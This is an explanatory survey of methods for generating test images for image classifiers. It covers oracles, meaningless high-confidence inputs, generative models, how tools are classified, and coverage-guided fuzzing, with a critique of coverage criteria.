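# Test input generation for image classifiers: the main methods and the weaknesses each reveals

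## What a test input generator is and when a test counts

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Developers train it on labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so nobody can find its mistakes by reading the source code. A test input generator is a program that makes new images to find ones the classifier gets wrong. Most of this research is recent. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the testing of learned systems, and 85% of the papers it counted had appeared since 2016.

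### Scores, confidence and accuracy

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, its score. A function called softmax then converts the scores s(1) to s(K) into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(K))]

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the largest value, and researchers usually treat that value as the classifier's confidence. Many deployed systems accept confident predictions automatically, so a confident error is accepted without any warning, as Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*.

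Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a held-out test set. They set aside some of their labelled images, train on the rest, and report the share of held-out images that the classifier labels correctly. Both sets come from the same collection, so they can have the same gaps. If the collection has no photographs of dogs at night, held-out accuracy won't show how well the classifier recognises them. Accuracy can drop even on new images collected in much the same way. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell significantly, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Held-out accuracy therefore seems a good guide to which classifier is better, but a less reliable guide to how accurate each will be on new images.

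A classifier can also be right for a bad reason. Training rewards good average performance regardless of which image features produce it, so a classifier may rely on the background, the lighting or an object that often appears alongside the target. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) found such shortcuts in classifiers with high accuracy. Fully fine-tuned convolutional networks tended to depend on local cues, while transformers trained with weaker supervision tended to depend on global ones such as the surroundings, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

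### The generate-and-check loop

Most generators run a similar loop. They start with a seed, which is an image or its encoded form, with a known label. They change the seed, run the classifier under test on the result, and apply a rule to decide whether the classifier's answer is wrong. They keep the images that the classifier gets wrong and either discard the others or change them further. Generators differ mainly in what they change, which may be pixels, a drawn outline, a generative model's internal representation of an image, or a text description.

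Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, give a version that is easy to follow. Their seed is a latent vector, a compact list of numbers that a generative model turns into an image. If the classifier already mislabels the seed's image, the program stops, because the aim is to find a small change that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Otherwise it makes 25 slightly different copies of the vector, generates their images, and computes a confidence margin for each:

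margin = p(expected class) − largest p of any other class

The margin is the score for the expected class minus the highest score for any other class. If the expected class scores 0.90 and the runner-up 0.06, the margin is 0.84. A negative margin, such as 0.48 − 0.50 = −0.02, is reported as a failure. While every margin is positive, the program keeps the ten vectors with the lowest margins, combines pairs of them, adds random noise to the offspring, and tries again, for up to 250 rounds. If a round brings no improvement, the program doubles the size of the noise.

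The search uses the margin because a right-or-wrong result would not show which of two correctly labeled images is closer to an error. This program needs only the classifier's output scores, so it is a black-box method. White-box methods also read internal values, such as the activity of individual neurons.

### The oracle problem

In ordinary software testing, the tester often knows the right answer beforehand. For example, a function that adds 2 and 3 should return 5. But a newly generated image doesn't come with a correct label. An oracle is the rule a tester uses to decide whether an answer is wrong. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the oracle problem as the situation in which verifying a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible. Work on image classifiers relies on four oracles.

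The easiest way to label a generated image is to reuse the seed's label. If the seed shows a 5 and the change is small, the new image presumably shows a 5 as well, and any other prediction counts as a failure. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, observe that existing generators assume the label carries over. Whether it does depends on what counts as a small change, and a search that keeps altering the image to get a different prediction can easily move it into a different class.

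Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a label by comparing two runs of the same program. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with the sine function. Because sin(x) equals sin(π − x), a program that returns different values for the two contains an error, whatever the correct value is. For images, a harmless change should not alter the prediction. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to image search, where the results for an altered query should stay in the original query's category. The method misses errors that are the same in both runs, such as labelling a 5 as a 6 before and after the change. If the classifier labels the seed correctly, however, comparing the two predictions gives the same result as checking the altered image against the seed's label.

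Chen and colleagues make the metamorphic rule more sensitive. Eyebrow shape is irrelevant to a classifier that detects glasses, so they count it as a weakness if altering the eyebrows moves the class score by more than a set threshold, even when the predicted label doesn't change. This rule requires deciding which features are irrelevant. They use a vision-language model, a system that interprets images and describes them in words, to make that decision, so its mistakes carry over to the oracle.

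Another option is to run several models on the same image and look for disagreement, as DeepXplore does, an early generator covered in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. If the image has one correct label, at least one of the disagreeing models must be wrong, though the disagreement does not identify which. This method misses errors that the models share. For example, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people could not recognise but that two separately trained networks both assigned to a class with at least 99.99% confidence.

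Finally, a tester can ask people what the image shows. Researchers check the other oracles against human answers, but people are slow, cost money and do not always agree. In Riccio and Tonella's study, two assessors looked at each image, and they agreed on only about three in four of the small pictures of house numbers.

### Meaningless images receive labels too

A square-root function can raise an error when it receives a negative number, but an image classifier has no comparable check. In Riccio and Tonella's example, an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car still returns an animal, because the file has the right dimensions. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, traces this to the closed-set assumption, which is that the classes in the training data are the only ones that exist. Softmax builds in this assumption because its values must add up to one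 over the listed classes, which don't include "none of these".

A classifier can be confident about images that belong to none of its classes. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports the mean confidence of a classifier of handwritten digits as 0.99 on real digits, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on smoothed random noise. With ten classes, confidence would be 0.1 if the classifier rated them all equally. Adjusting the noise to raise the confidence brought the mean to 1.00, although the images still had no visible resemblance to digits.

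They also proved a result that helps explain this. In networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero, the scores become linear functions far from the training data. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers then widens the gaps between the scores, and softmax turns these widening gaps into near-certainty. The theorem does not strictly cover images, because pixel values have upper and lower limits, but the measurements do include images.

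Developers can make the system abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold. This catches some ordinary noise but not noise classified with a confidence of 1.00. Retraining also helps only in part. Hein and colleagues devised a training method that cut the confidence on clothing to 0.24 but left it at 0.75 on handwritten letters, which look much more like digits. Nguyen and colleagues retrained digit classifiers with an extra class for the fooling images, but could still evolve new images that fooled them.

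This matters because almost all possible images are meaningless. A small greyscale digit image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256 to the power 784 different images, a number with 1,889 digits. Nearly all of them look like static. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses the distances between neighbouring images in a dataset to estimate how many variables it takes to describe the images that people actually collect. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the estimate is 7 to 13, depending on how many neighbours are counted. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it is 26 to 43, although each image consists of 150,528 numbers.

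Meaningful images occupy a thin, curved region of pixel space. A generator that drew pixels at random would produce static, and the labels the classifier gave it would reveal little about the classifier. Blending real images can also leave the region. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) notes that the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image. Generators therefore rely on seed images and on models that have learned roughly where the region lies.

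### True failures, changed digits and blobs

Suppose the seed is a clear handwritten 9, the generator returns three altered versions, and the classifier labels each one as a 4. The oracle's expected label is 9, so all three are reported as failures.

One version has a slightly open loop, but anybody would still read it as a 9. This is a true failure, because the classifier is wrong about an image whose meaning is clear. In another version, the loop is so open that people read a 4. The image is valid, meaning that a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, but it lacks label preservation, since it no longer shows the class of its seed. Here the classifier is right and the oracle is wrong. The third version is a blob that nobody would take for a digit, so it is invalid and no answer to it could be correct.

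The distinction changes the failure count considerably. One generator that Maryam and colleagues tested produced 99 reported failures from 99 digit seeds. Human assessors agreed that 73 of the images showed a digit, but only 36 still showed the seed's digit, so counting all 99 as failures would give a total nearly three times too high.

Validity is also a weaker requirement than realism. A digitally altered image of a dog may look like nothing a camera would record, but it is a valid test for an animal classifier if it still plainly shows a dog.

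In *Testing machine learning based systems*, Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) adopt the distinction software engineers make between a failure, where a system does not do what it should, and a fault, the defect that causes it. The fault in a conventional program might be one wrong instruction, but in a classifier it is more likely to be a gap in the training images or a learned dependence on the wrong feature. A single fault of this kind can produce hundreds of failures, so a generator that finds a hundred misread 9s with open loops may have found only one fault.

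### Three kinds of generative model

Several families of generator rely on a model that has learned to produce images, and three designs recur.

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. Generators mostly use the variational form, in which training penalises poor reconstructions and also pushes the latent vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution. This makes the latent space smooth, so a small change to the vector usually makes a small change to the image. A tester can encode an existing labelled image, shift its vector a little and decode the result. The decoded images tend to lose quality as their subjects become more complex.

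A generative adversarial network also trains two networks, but in competition. The generator learns to turn random latent vectors into realistic images, while the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The images are often more realistic than an autoencoder's, but training is less stable and sometimes ends in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a narrow range of images. Conditional versions also take a class label as input, so a tester can ask for a 7 and use "7" as the expected label.

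A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to images step by step until almost nothing of them is left. To make a new image, it starts from noise and repeatedly removes some of it. In systems such as Stable Diffusion, a text prompt steers the process, so the tester can name the desired class in words. Diffusion models handle complex images best but are much slower than the other generators. In the MNIST experiments by Maryam and colleagues, generating one digit took about 960 milliseconds with a diffusion model, 0.7 with an adversarial network and 0.27 with an autoencoder.

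### How testing differs from an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack makes a tiny change to an image, often too small for a person to see, so that the classifier changes its answer. Nguyen and colleagues cite an image of a lion that a network labelled a library after such a change. An attacker only wants a wrong answer, so one image is enough. A tester wants to learn where the classifier is weak on images it could plausibly receive, so that someone can repair it, and this requires a variety of misclassified images.

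Test generators and adversarial attacks use heavily overlapping techniques. Both may start from a correctly classified image, lower the confidence margin, and assume the change is too small to alter the true label. DLFuzz, which Zhang and colleagues list among the test generators, explicitly aims to produce adversarial examples. Riccio and Tonella argue that such methods belong more to security testing than to functional testing, since finely tuned pixel noise hardly ever occurs in use unless a camera malfunctions. They seem right about frequency. But misclassifying an adversarial image that still clearly shows its original class is a true failure, and it shows that the classifier's boundary between two classes runs very close to an ordinary picture.

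## How the methods have been classified

DeepXplore and DLFuzz, two early generators, both change the pixels of existing images to try to activate as many of the classifier's neurons as possible. Riccio and colleagues' 2020 survey put DeepXplore under search-based generation and DLFuzz under input mutation. Riccio and Tonella later put both under raw input manipulation. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) put both under gradient-based optimization. All these placements are defensible, because some classes describe what a generator alters and others describe how it decides what to try next.

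### Classes based on what the generator alters

Riccio and Tonella distinguish three approaches by the form the image is in when the generator changes it. In raw input manipulation, the generator changes pixel values directly, usually by adding a faint mask of changes to a seed image that the classifier labels correctly. In the generative approach, it changes the internal representation of a learned model, such as an autoencoder's latent vector, and the model turns the result into an image. In model-based input manipulation, where "model" means a model of the image and not a neural network, it converts the image into a description that a person has designed for the task, changes the description and converts it back. For a handwritten digit, the description can be a vector drawing, which stores the strokes as curves with movable control points.

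This division is a good guide to how far a generator can move from its seeds and what a tester needs before starting. Changing images directly requires only some labelled images, but small changes leave many other valid images untested. A generative model can produce images quite unlike the original dataset, though their quality depends on the model and its training images. A designed description with suitable constraints keeps the images realistic, but it requires a good description of the subject, which is feasible for digits and much harder for photographs of dogs.

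Other papers use much the same classes under different names. The earlier *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), which introduced the generator DeepJanus, distinguished only raw and model-based methods. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) has all three classes but calls the generative one latent space manipulation. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) keeps that name and replaces "model-based" with "semantic input manipulation", a term that covers the words of a film review and the course of a simulated road as well as the strokes of a digit. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) uses "model-based", "raw input" and "latent-space" manipulation.

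"Latent space" is a narrower name than "generative", because a tester who types a prompt uses a generative model without manipulating a latent vector. Chen and colleagues, in their work on learned shortcuts, use the broader name "generative AI-based techniques", which fits prompted generation better.

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) reduces the classes to two. Perturbation-based methods make small changes to the pixels of existing images. Generative model methods use adversarial networks or autoencoders to produce new images that resemble the training data. These classes cover the four tools the paper compares, but not generators that work on vector drawings.

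### Classes based on how the generator proceeds

Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, which measures how much of the classifier's behaviour the tests have exercised and uses that measure to direct further testing. Much of this work is fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly alters inputs and runs the system on them. The review groups the ways of altering an input into four strategies.

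Gradient-based optimization computes how a small change to each pixel would affect an objective, such as the activity of chosen neurons, and then changes the pixels to increase that objective. Search-based mutation uses a heuristic, such as an evolutionary algorithm, to select among candidate changes by their scores. Metamorphic mutation applies transformations that should not alter the meaning of the image, such as changing the brightness, rotating the image slightly or adding fog. Generative model-based mutation uses a learned model to produce the altered image.

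Guo and colleagues' main table lists 15 gradient-based tools and only three generative ones, but this undercounts the tools that use generative models because some appear elsewhere. CIT4DNN works in the latent space of an autoencoder, but they discuss it separately, under combinatorial testing, a technique that systematically covers combinations of parameter values. They list DeepWalk as search-based, although it moves through the latent space of a generative adversarial network.

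The 2020 survey by Riccio and colleagues also mixes different kinds of category. Its 52 uses of input generation, which cover machine-learning systems of all kinds, include 16 of input mutation, 13 of search and 5 of adversarial generation. Mutation is a kind of change, search is a way of selecting changes, and "adversarial" mainly describes the purpose. A tool that mutates images and searches the results for ones that fool the classifier could go into any of the three categories.

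Classifications that cover AI systems in general also group methods by the target under test, the oracle and the type of failure. These criteria are useful when the target might be a compiler that can crash. With image classifiers, the target is always a trained model and the failure is normally a wrong label, so of these three only the oracle helps to tell methods apart.

### Search, mutation and generation can occur in one tool

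The terms "search-based", "mutation-based" and "generative" describe different aspects of a method. Search is a way of choosing the next image. Mutation means altering something existing, whether pixels, a drawing or a latent vector, and "generative" refers to what produces the image. DeepWalk combines all three: it converts a seed into a latent vector, mutates the vector, and uses the coverage gained so far to choose the direction and size of its next step.

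The survey by Guo and colleagues contains good evidence for treating a tool's search method and what that method acts on as separate questions. Its entries for search-based tools often list both, such as a genetic algorithm and image transformations. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* likewise describes DeepHyperion and DeepMetis as search-based tools within the model-based family.

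A tool can also combine mutation with a generative model without searching. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, which encodes a seed image, moves its latent code a set distance towards that of an image from another class, and decodes the result. LATTE takes one step per pair of images and doesn't use the classifier's output to choose the next step.

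Two tools in the same family can perform very differently. DeepJanus and XMutant, the generator that Chen, Biagiola and colleagues introduce, both move the control points of vector drawings. DeepJanus mutates them at random, while XMutant uses a heat map of the pixels that most influence the classifier to choose which points to move and where. In digit recognition, XMutant produced up to 125% more reported failures than DeepJanus and found them up to seven times faster. Human assessors also judged that its digits kept their labels more often, so the gain doesn't seem to come from turning digits into other digits.

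The term "gradient-based" is ambiguous in the same way. HyNeA, a generator by Weissl and colleagues, uses gradients to steer a diffusion model rather than to add the faint pixel noise many testers associate with them. The survey by Guo and colleagues lists GradFuzz, despite its name, among the metamorphic tools. GradFuzz alters images with ordinary transformations and uses gradients to measure coverage.

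The table separates these questions for eleven tools, using descriptions by Riccio and Tonella, Mzoughi and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, Duan and colleagues, Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, and Weissl and colleagues.

| Tool | What it alters or builds from | What guides it | Access | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels: lighting, noisy patches | Gradients towards model disagreement and higher neuron coverage | White-box | Disagreement between models |
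| DLFuzz | Pixels: added noise | Gradients towards an error and higher neuron coverage | White-box | Prediction differs from the seed's |
| DeepHunter | Pixels: brightness, geometry | Coverage, used to select and keep seeds | White-box for coverage | Prediction differs from the seed's |
| AdvGAN | Pixels: a pattern from a trained network | Training to fool the classifier | Black-box once trained | Seed's label |
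| SINVAD | Latent vector of an autoencoder | Output scores or novelty of neuron activity | Either, depending on the guide | Seed's label |
| CIT4DNN | Latent vector of an autoencoder | Coverage of combinations of latent regions | Black-box | Disagreement between models |
| LATTE | Latent code of an autoencoder | Direction of an image from another class | Black-box | Prediction differs from the seed's, or two models disagree |
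| DeepJanus | Control points of a vector drawing | Search for the frontier of correct behaviour, and diversity | Black-box | Seed's label |
| XMutant | Control points of a vector drawing | Heat map of influential pixels | White-box for heat maps from gradients | Seed's label |
| FuzzGAN | Noise and a class label | Activity of selected neurons | White-box | Requested class |
| HyNeA | Noise, through a side network attached to a diffusion model | Gradients from the classifier's output | White-box | Intended class |

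Sources disagree on some entries in the access column. Mzoughi and colleagues call DeepHunter white-box because it measures neuron coverage. Guo and colleagues call the kind of mutation DeepHunter uses black-box because coverage affects only which seeds it selects and keeps, not how it alters them. The white-box label is more useful to a tester without access to the neurons, since DeepHunter cannot run its full loop without that access. Mzoughi and colleagues also label SINVAD black-box, though they describe its strategy as an autoencoder with neuron coverage, which requires internal values. Riccio and Tonella list both kinds of access for SINVAD, one for each way of guiding it.

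A black-box tool may need more than the classifier. Riccio and colleagues add a level called data-box access, where the tester needs the training data as well as the classifier's inputs and outputs. They found it in 11 of 70 papers. None of the later schemes uses this level, although it would be useful for latent-space tools. SINVAD, for example, can work with only the scores from the classifier, but someone must first train an autoencoder on suitable images.

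The oracle varies independently of the other columns. For example, Duan and colleagues use LATTE's method with both a before-and-after comparison and a comparison of two models. Changing the oracle can change how many failures the same set of images appears to contain.

### Four hard cases

AdvGAN trains a network to output a pattern of pixel changes, which it then adds to an existing image, called the seed. Mzoughi and colleagues classify it as generative because a network produces the pattern, but by Riccio and Tonella's criterion it is raw input manipulation because it changes the seed's pixels. Riccio and Tonella's criterion better predicts the kind of images AdvGAN produces. Mzoughi and colleagues expect generative methods to be able to produce images that differ significantly from the original dataset, but AdvGAN's training rewards visual similarity to the seed.

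The two tools in their generative class also performed differently in their own experiments. They enlarged AdvGAN's network to handle ImageNet photographs of 300 × 300 pixels, but could not adapt SINVAD's autoencoder to that size, probably because AdvGAN has to produce only a set of changes, while SINVAD has to produce the entire photograph. Unlike "raw input", the generative label does indicate that AdvGAN's network must be trained before the first test, and that each test afterwards takes a single pass through it.

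Riccio and Tonella classify SINVAD as generative, as do Mzoughi and colleagues. Guo and colleagues would classify it as search-based if they treated it as they treat DeepWalk. A tester can correctly infer from the generative label that SINVAD's images will be only as good as its autoencoder, but not whether SINVAD needs the classifier's internal values.

DeepJanus fits neither class in the two-part scheme of Mzoughi and colleagues, since it changes a vector drawing instead of pixels and uses no learned image generator. Calling it search-based would group it with SINVAD, although DeepJanus requires a vector format for digits and SINVAD requires a trained autoencoder. The term "model-based" reflects DeepJanus's requirement but not its aim, which is to reach the frontier where the classifier's behaviour changes and to spread images along it. A tester who only wants many failures may therefore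 prefer another model-based tool.

Text-prompted generation without a seed image is hard to place in any scheme based on alteration, because there is no earlier image to compare the result with. It fits easily into the broad generative class of Mzoughi and colleagues, but poorly into "latent space manipulation" unless the tester also changes the latent vector. Guo and colleagues already have a related problem with FuzzGAN, which they list under input mutation even though their table shows no mechanism for selecting seeds.

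Without a seed, the expected label also comes from a different source, the prompt. A label taken from a seed can be wrong because the generator changed the image too much, whereas one taken from a prompt can be wrong because the model didn't generate what the tester requested. For example, if a tester requests a wolf and the model generates a husky, the oracle reports a failure when the classifier correctly outputs "husky". None of these schemes classifies methods by the source of the expected label, so a tester has to check it separately for each tool.

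## Mutating existing images under the guidance of coverage

Coverage-guided fuzzing generates many test images by changing existing ones in ways that should not alter what they show, such as slightly darkening a photograph of a dog. Software engineers developed the technique for ordinary programs. A fuzzer makes random changes to an input file, runs the program on it, and keeps the file if the program executes code that no earlier file reached. It then makes further changes to the files it kept, so it can reach code deep in the program in small steps.

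*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) points out that a neural network often executes the same code whatever image it receives. Fuzzers for classifiers therefore need a measure of progress other than code coverage. They track the values inside the network, and a coverage criterion defines which values count as new.

### DeepHunter's loop

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) starts from test images that the classifier labels correctly. The experiments on handwritten digits used 1,000 of these seed images in ten batches of 100. The program keeps the batches in a pool and repeatedly picks one, alters some of its images, and keeps or discards the results.

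It favours batches it has rarely used. If f(B) is the number of times it has already fuzzed batch B, the probability of selecting that batch is

P(B) = 1 − f(B)/γ, but never less than p_min

With γ = 20 and p_min = 0.1, a new batch has probability 1, a batch used ten times has 0.5, and a batch used 18 times or more stays at 0.1. Within the batch, the program tries more mutations on images that have changed little so far.

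Each attempt applies one of eight transformations at a random strength. Contrast, brightness, blur and noise transformations alter pixel values, while translation, scaling, shearing and rotation move the pixels.

Small changes can add up until the subject is unrecognisable, so DeepHunter limits them. An image can undergo only one geometric transformation across all its mutations. Its pixel values can be changed repeatedly, within limits set by two parameters, α and β. If the share of changed pixels is below α, those pixels can change by any amount. Otherwise, every pixel must change by less than β × 255, where 255 is the full brightness range. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, up to 15 pixels of a 784-pixel digit image could change by any amount, or all of them could change by up to 50 levels.

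Rotating a digit changes many pixels even if its brightness stays the same. After a rotation, DeepHunter therefore compares the image with a copy of the seed that has undergone only that rotation. Xie and colleagues assume that images within these limits keep their meaning.

If the classifier labels an altered image differently from its seed, the program reports a failure and does not alter that image again. The correctly labelled images form a new batch, which the program adds to the pool if it raises coverage and discards otherwise. The program can therefore rotate a digit in one round, darken it in the next and blur it in a third, but only if each intermediate batch raised coverage.

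### TensorFuzz looks for other defects

TensorFuzz runs a similar loop but differs in almost every part. It adds white noise to images, with an optional cap on how far any pixel may move from its original value. It selects recently added images much more often than older ones, on the theory that they are the most likely to produce new coverage. To measure coverage, it stores the network's values at a chosen layer, often the output scores or the layer before them. An altered image counts as new if its values are more than a set distance from the nearest stored ones.

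TensorFuzz also looks for different kinds of failure. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with deliberately unsafe arithmetic and searched for images that made it output NaN ("not a number") values. TensorFuzz found such an image in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Odena and Goodfellow also compared a classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images, but for about 70% of the images it started from, TensorFuzz found a nearby image on which they disagreed.

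Neither experiment needed an expected label, because an invalid number is always an error and the second experiment used disagreement as its oracle. The experiments reveal little about how well a classifier handles darker or tilted photographs, which DeepHunter tests.

### What the coverage criteria measure

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the oldest of these criteria. It scales the outputs of each layer to run from 0 to 1 and sets a threshold t:

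neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test image / all neurons

Suppose a layer has five neurons and two test images produce these outputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Image B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

At a threshold of 0.5, image A activates two of the five neurons (1 and 4), so coverage is 40%. Image B adds neuron 2 and raises coverage to 60%, so a fuzzer would keep B. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. The same two images together cover 80% of the neurons at 0.2 and 40% at 0.75.

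K-multisection coverage requires more than a single activation. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training images, divides that range into k equal sections, and calculates the share of all sections that the tests reach. If the outputs in the table were unscaled, every neuron had ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and k were 4, there would be 20 sections, and images A and B would reach seven of them, or 35%.

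Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range. Each neuron has one region below its lowest training output and one above its highest, which makes ten regions in the example. Images A and B reach none. An image that gave neuron 5 an output of 1.2 would reach one, for 10% coverage. Ordinary images rarely produce outputs in these regions. Across seven networks, Xie and colleagues' seeds covered 0.4% of the boundary regions on average, and DeepHunter raised this to 10.8%.

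Surprise coverage considers the whole pattern of values near the end of the network, usually in the last layers. This is the classifier's own latent space, not that of an image generator. In the distance-based version, a is the training image nearest to the test image x among those with the same predicted class:

surprise(x) = distance from x to a / distance from a to the nearest training image of another predicted class

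If the distances are 2 and 4, the surprise is their ratio, 0.5. The tester divides the possible scores, up to a chosen maximum, into equal intervals and measures the share of intervals that contain at least one test image's score. One variant replaces the ratio with an estimate of how rare the image's activation values were in training. Another uses a distance that accounts for how widely a class spreads in each direction.

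Latent space class dispersion is simpler. In *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025) find the centre of each class by averaging its training images. They then calculate the mean distance of the class's test images from that centre, and average these means over all classes. If two test images of the digit 5 lie 3 and 5 units from their class's centre, the dispersion for that class is 4.

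### FuzzInsight: which choices matter

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, October 2026) compared these criteria in one fuzzer based on DeepHunter. It paired seven criteria with three ways of choosing seeds and ran the 21 combinations on four datasets, 84 configurations in all. The datasets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs of 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100). Every test image that the classifier labelled correctly served as a seed, and each run lasted up to 15,000 iterations.

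The transformations include fog, rain, motion blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. Because fog alters almost every pixel, the fuzzer does not use DeepHunter's kind of limit on pixel changes. The reasoning is sound, since such limits suit faint noise better than weather, but omitting the limit removes a safeguard against unrecognisable images.

Seed use is the share of available seeds from which a run produced at least one reported failure. It averaged 64.61% with DeepHunter's way of choosing seeds, but only 6.99% with a version of TensorFuzz's that draws from the five newest images and one random one. It averaged 77.58% with the new method, Equalized Sampling, which passes over an original seed once it has had its quota of about 100 mutations. Equalized Sampling's lead over DeepHunter's method varied, and on images of house numbers the two were almost level, at 48.82% and 48.10%.

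The criteria differed in running time. A run guided by class dispersion took about 128 minutes on average. Neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, and k-multisection coverage, with 1,500 sections per neuron, took more than two days.

The slow criteria brought little benefit. On CIFAR-100, runs guided by dispersion reached 79.83% k-multisection coverage, while runs guided by k-multisection coverage itself reached 75.83%. This gives reason to doubt that the criteria steer the search much. All 84 configurations used some criterion, so the comparison does not show how well the same transformations would do without one.

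Fuzzers can also be sped up by processing more images at once. DeepHunter classifies images in batches but alters them one by one. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, June 2026) describes a fuzzer that carries out every step on a whole batch, keeping each image within set limits around its original. It processed up to 40 times as many images as a one-at-a-time fuzzer and found four times as many violations in the same time, which suggests that processing more images brings diminishing returns.

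### What retraining on fuzzed images proves

Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner also retrained each classifier on the failures found under one criterion and tested it on failures found under the others. Mean accuracy on these held-out fuzzed images rose from 2.82% to 80.36%. Accuracy on the original test set fell by only 0.37 points on average.

The gain is less impressive than it looks. The original classifier had misclassified the held-out images, so its accuracy on them was bound to be near zero. These images also came from the same transformations as the retraining images, and often from the same seeds. For example, the retraining set could include a foggy version of a house number while the held-out set included a blurred version of the same one.

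The gain shows that the classifiers could learn to handle fog, blur and the other transformations as this program renders them, so the failures were repairable. It does not show whether the classifiers also improved on real fog or on a transformation absent from retraining. A tester could find out by withholding one transformation and a group of seeds altogether, or by collecting photographs in bad weather. Another useful comparison would be retraining on randomly transformed images without any fuzzing.

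The small loss of accuracy on the original test set calls for similar caution. The seeds came from that test set, so the classifier was retrained on altered copies of many of the images later used to measure its accuracy, which would help it keep labelling them correctly. This can't explain the whole result, because accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 images rose by more than three points. The classifier had labelled every seed correctly before retraining, so the rise must have come from images that were not seeds.

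The choice of seeds mattered more in retraining than the choice of coverage criterion, which made only a modest difference. With TensorFuzz's seed selection, accuracy on the original test sets fell by 21.05 points on average and by 42.77 on CIFAR-100, probably because the retraining images were derived from so few originals.

### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

Guo and colleagues identify the assumption behind coverage-guided testing as the idea that greater coverage makes errors more likely to come to light, and they list the strength of this link as an open problem. The idea comes from ordinary programs, where a test cannot reveal a bug in a line that it never executes. For a classifier, the argument needs four premises:

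1. Each neuron, or each section of its range, corresponds to a distinct part of the classifier's behaviour.
2. Tests that reach more of these units exercise more of the behaviour.
3. Tests that exercise more of the behaviour reveal more errors.
4. The errors they reveal are ones that matter in use.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, challenge the comparison between neurons and lines of code because neurons work in combination and a single one may respond to several unrelated things. One visualised neuron cited in the paper responds to cats, foxes and cars, so activating it once gives little indication of which of these the tests have covered.

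Even if every neuron did detect one distinct feature, full coverage could leave most behaviour untested. Five neurons that are either on or off have 32 possible patterns. One image that switches on all five gives 100% coverage but leaves 31 patterns untested. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' driving example, a single picture of a car beside a stop sign covers both the car neuron and the stop-sign neuron, so testing either object alone would add no coverage.

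Neuron coverage can also be very easy or very hard to achieve. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random digit images activated nearly all of a classifier's neurons. In DeepXplore's experiments, all 10,000 test digits covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, at a threshold of 0.75. Much of the difference probably comes from the threshold. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments, unaltered image sets averaged 85.61% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 1.20% at 0.75.

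The finer criteria address the complaint that coverage is too easy to achieve, but high coverage under them may not be what exposes failures. In preliminary experiments, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, found that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural images are sparse there. They argue that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from a search designed to fool the classifier.

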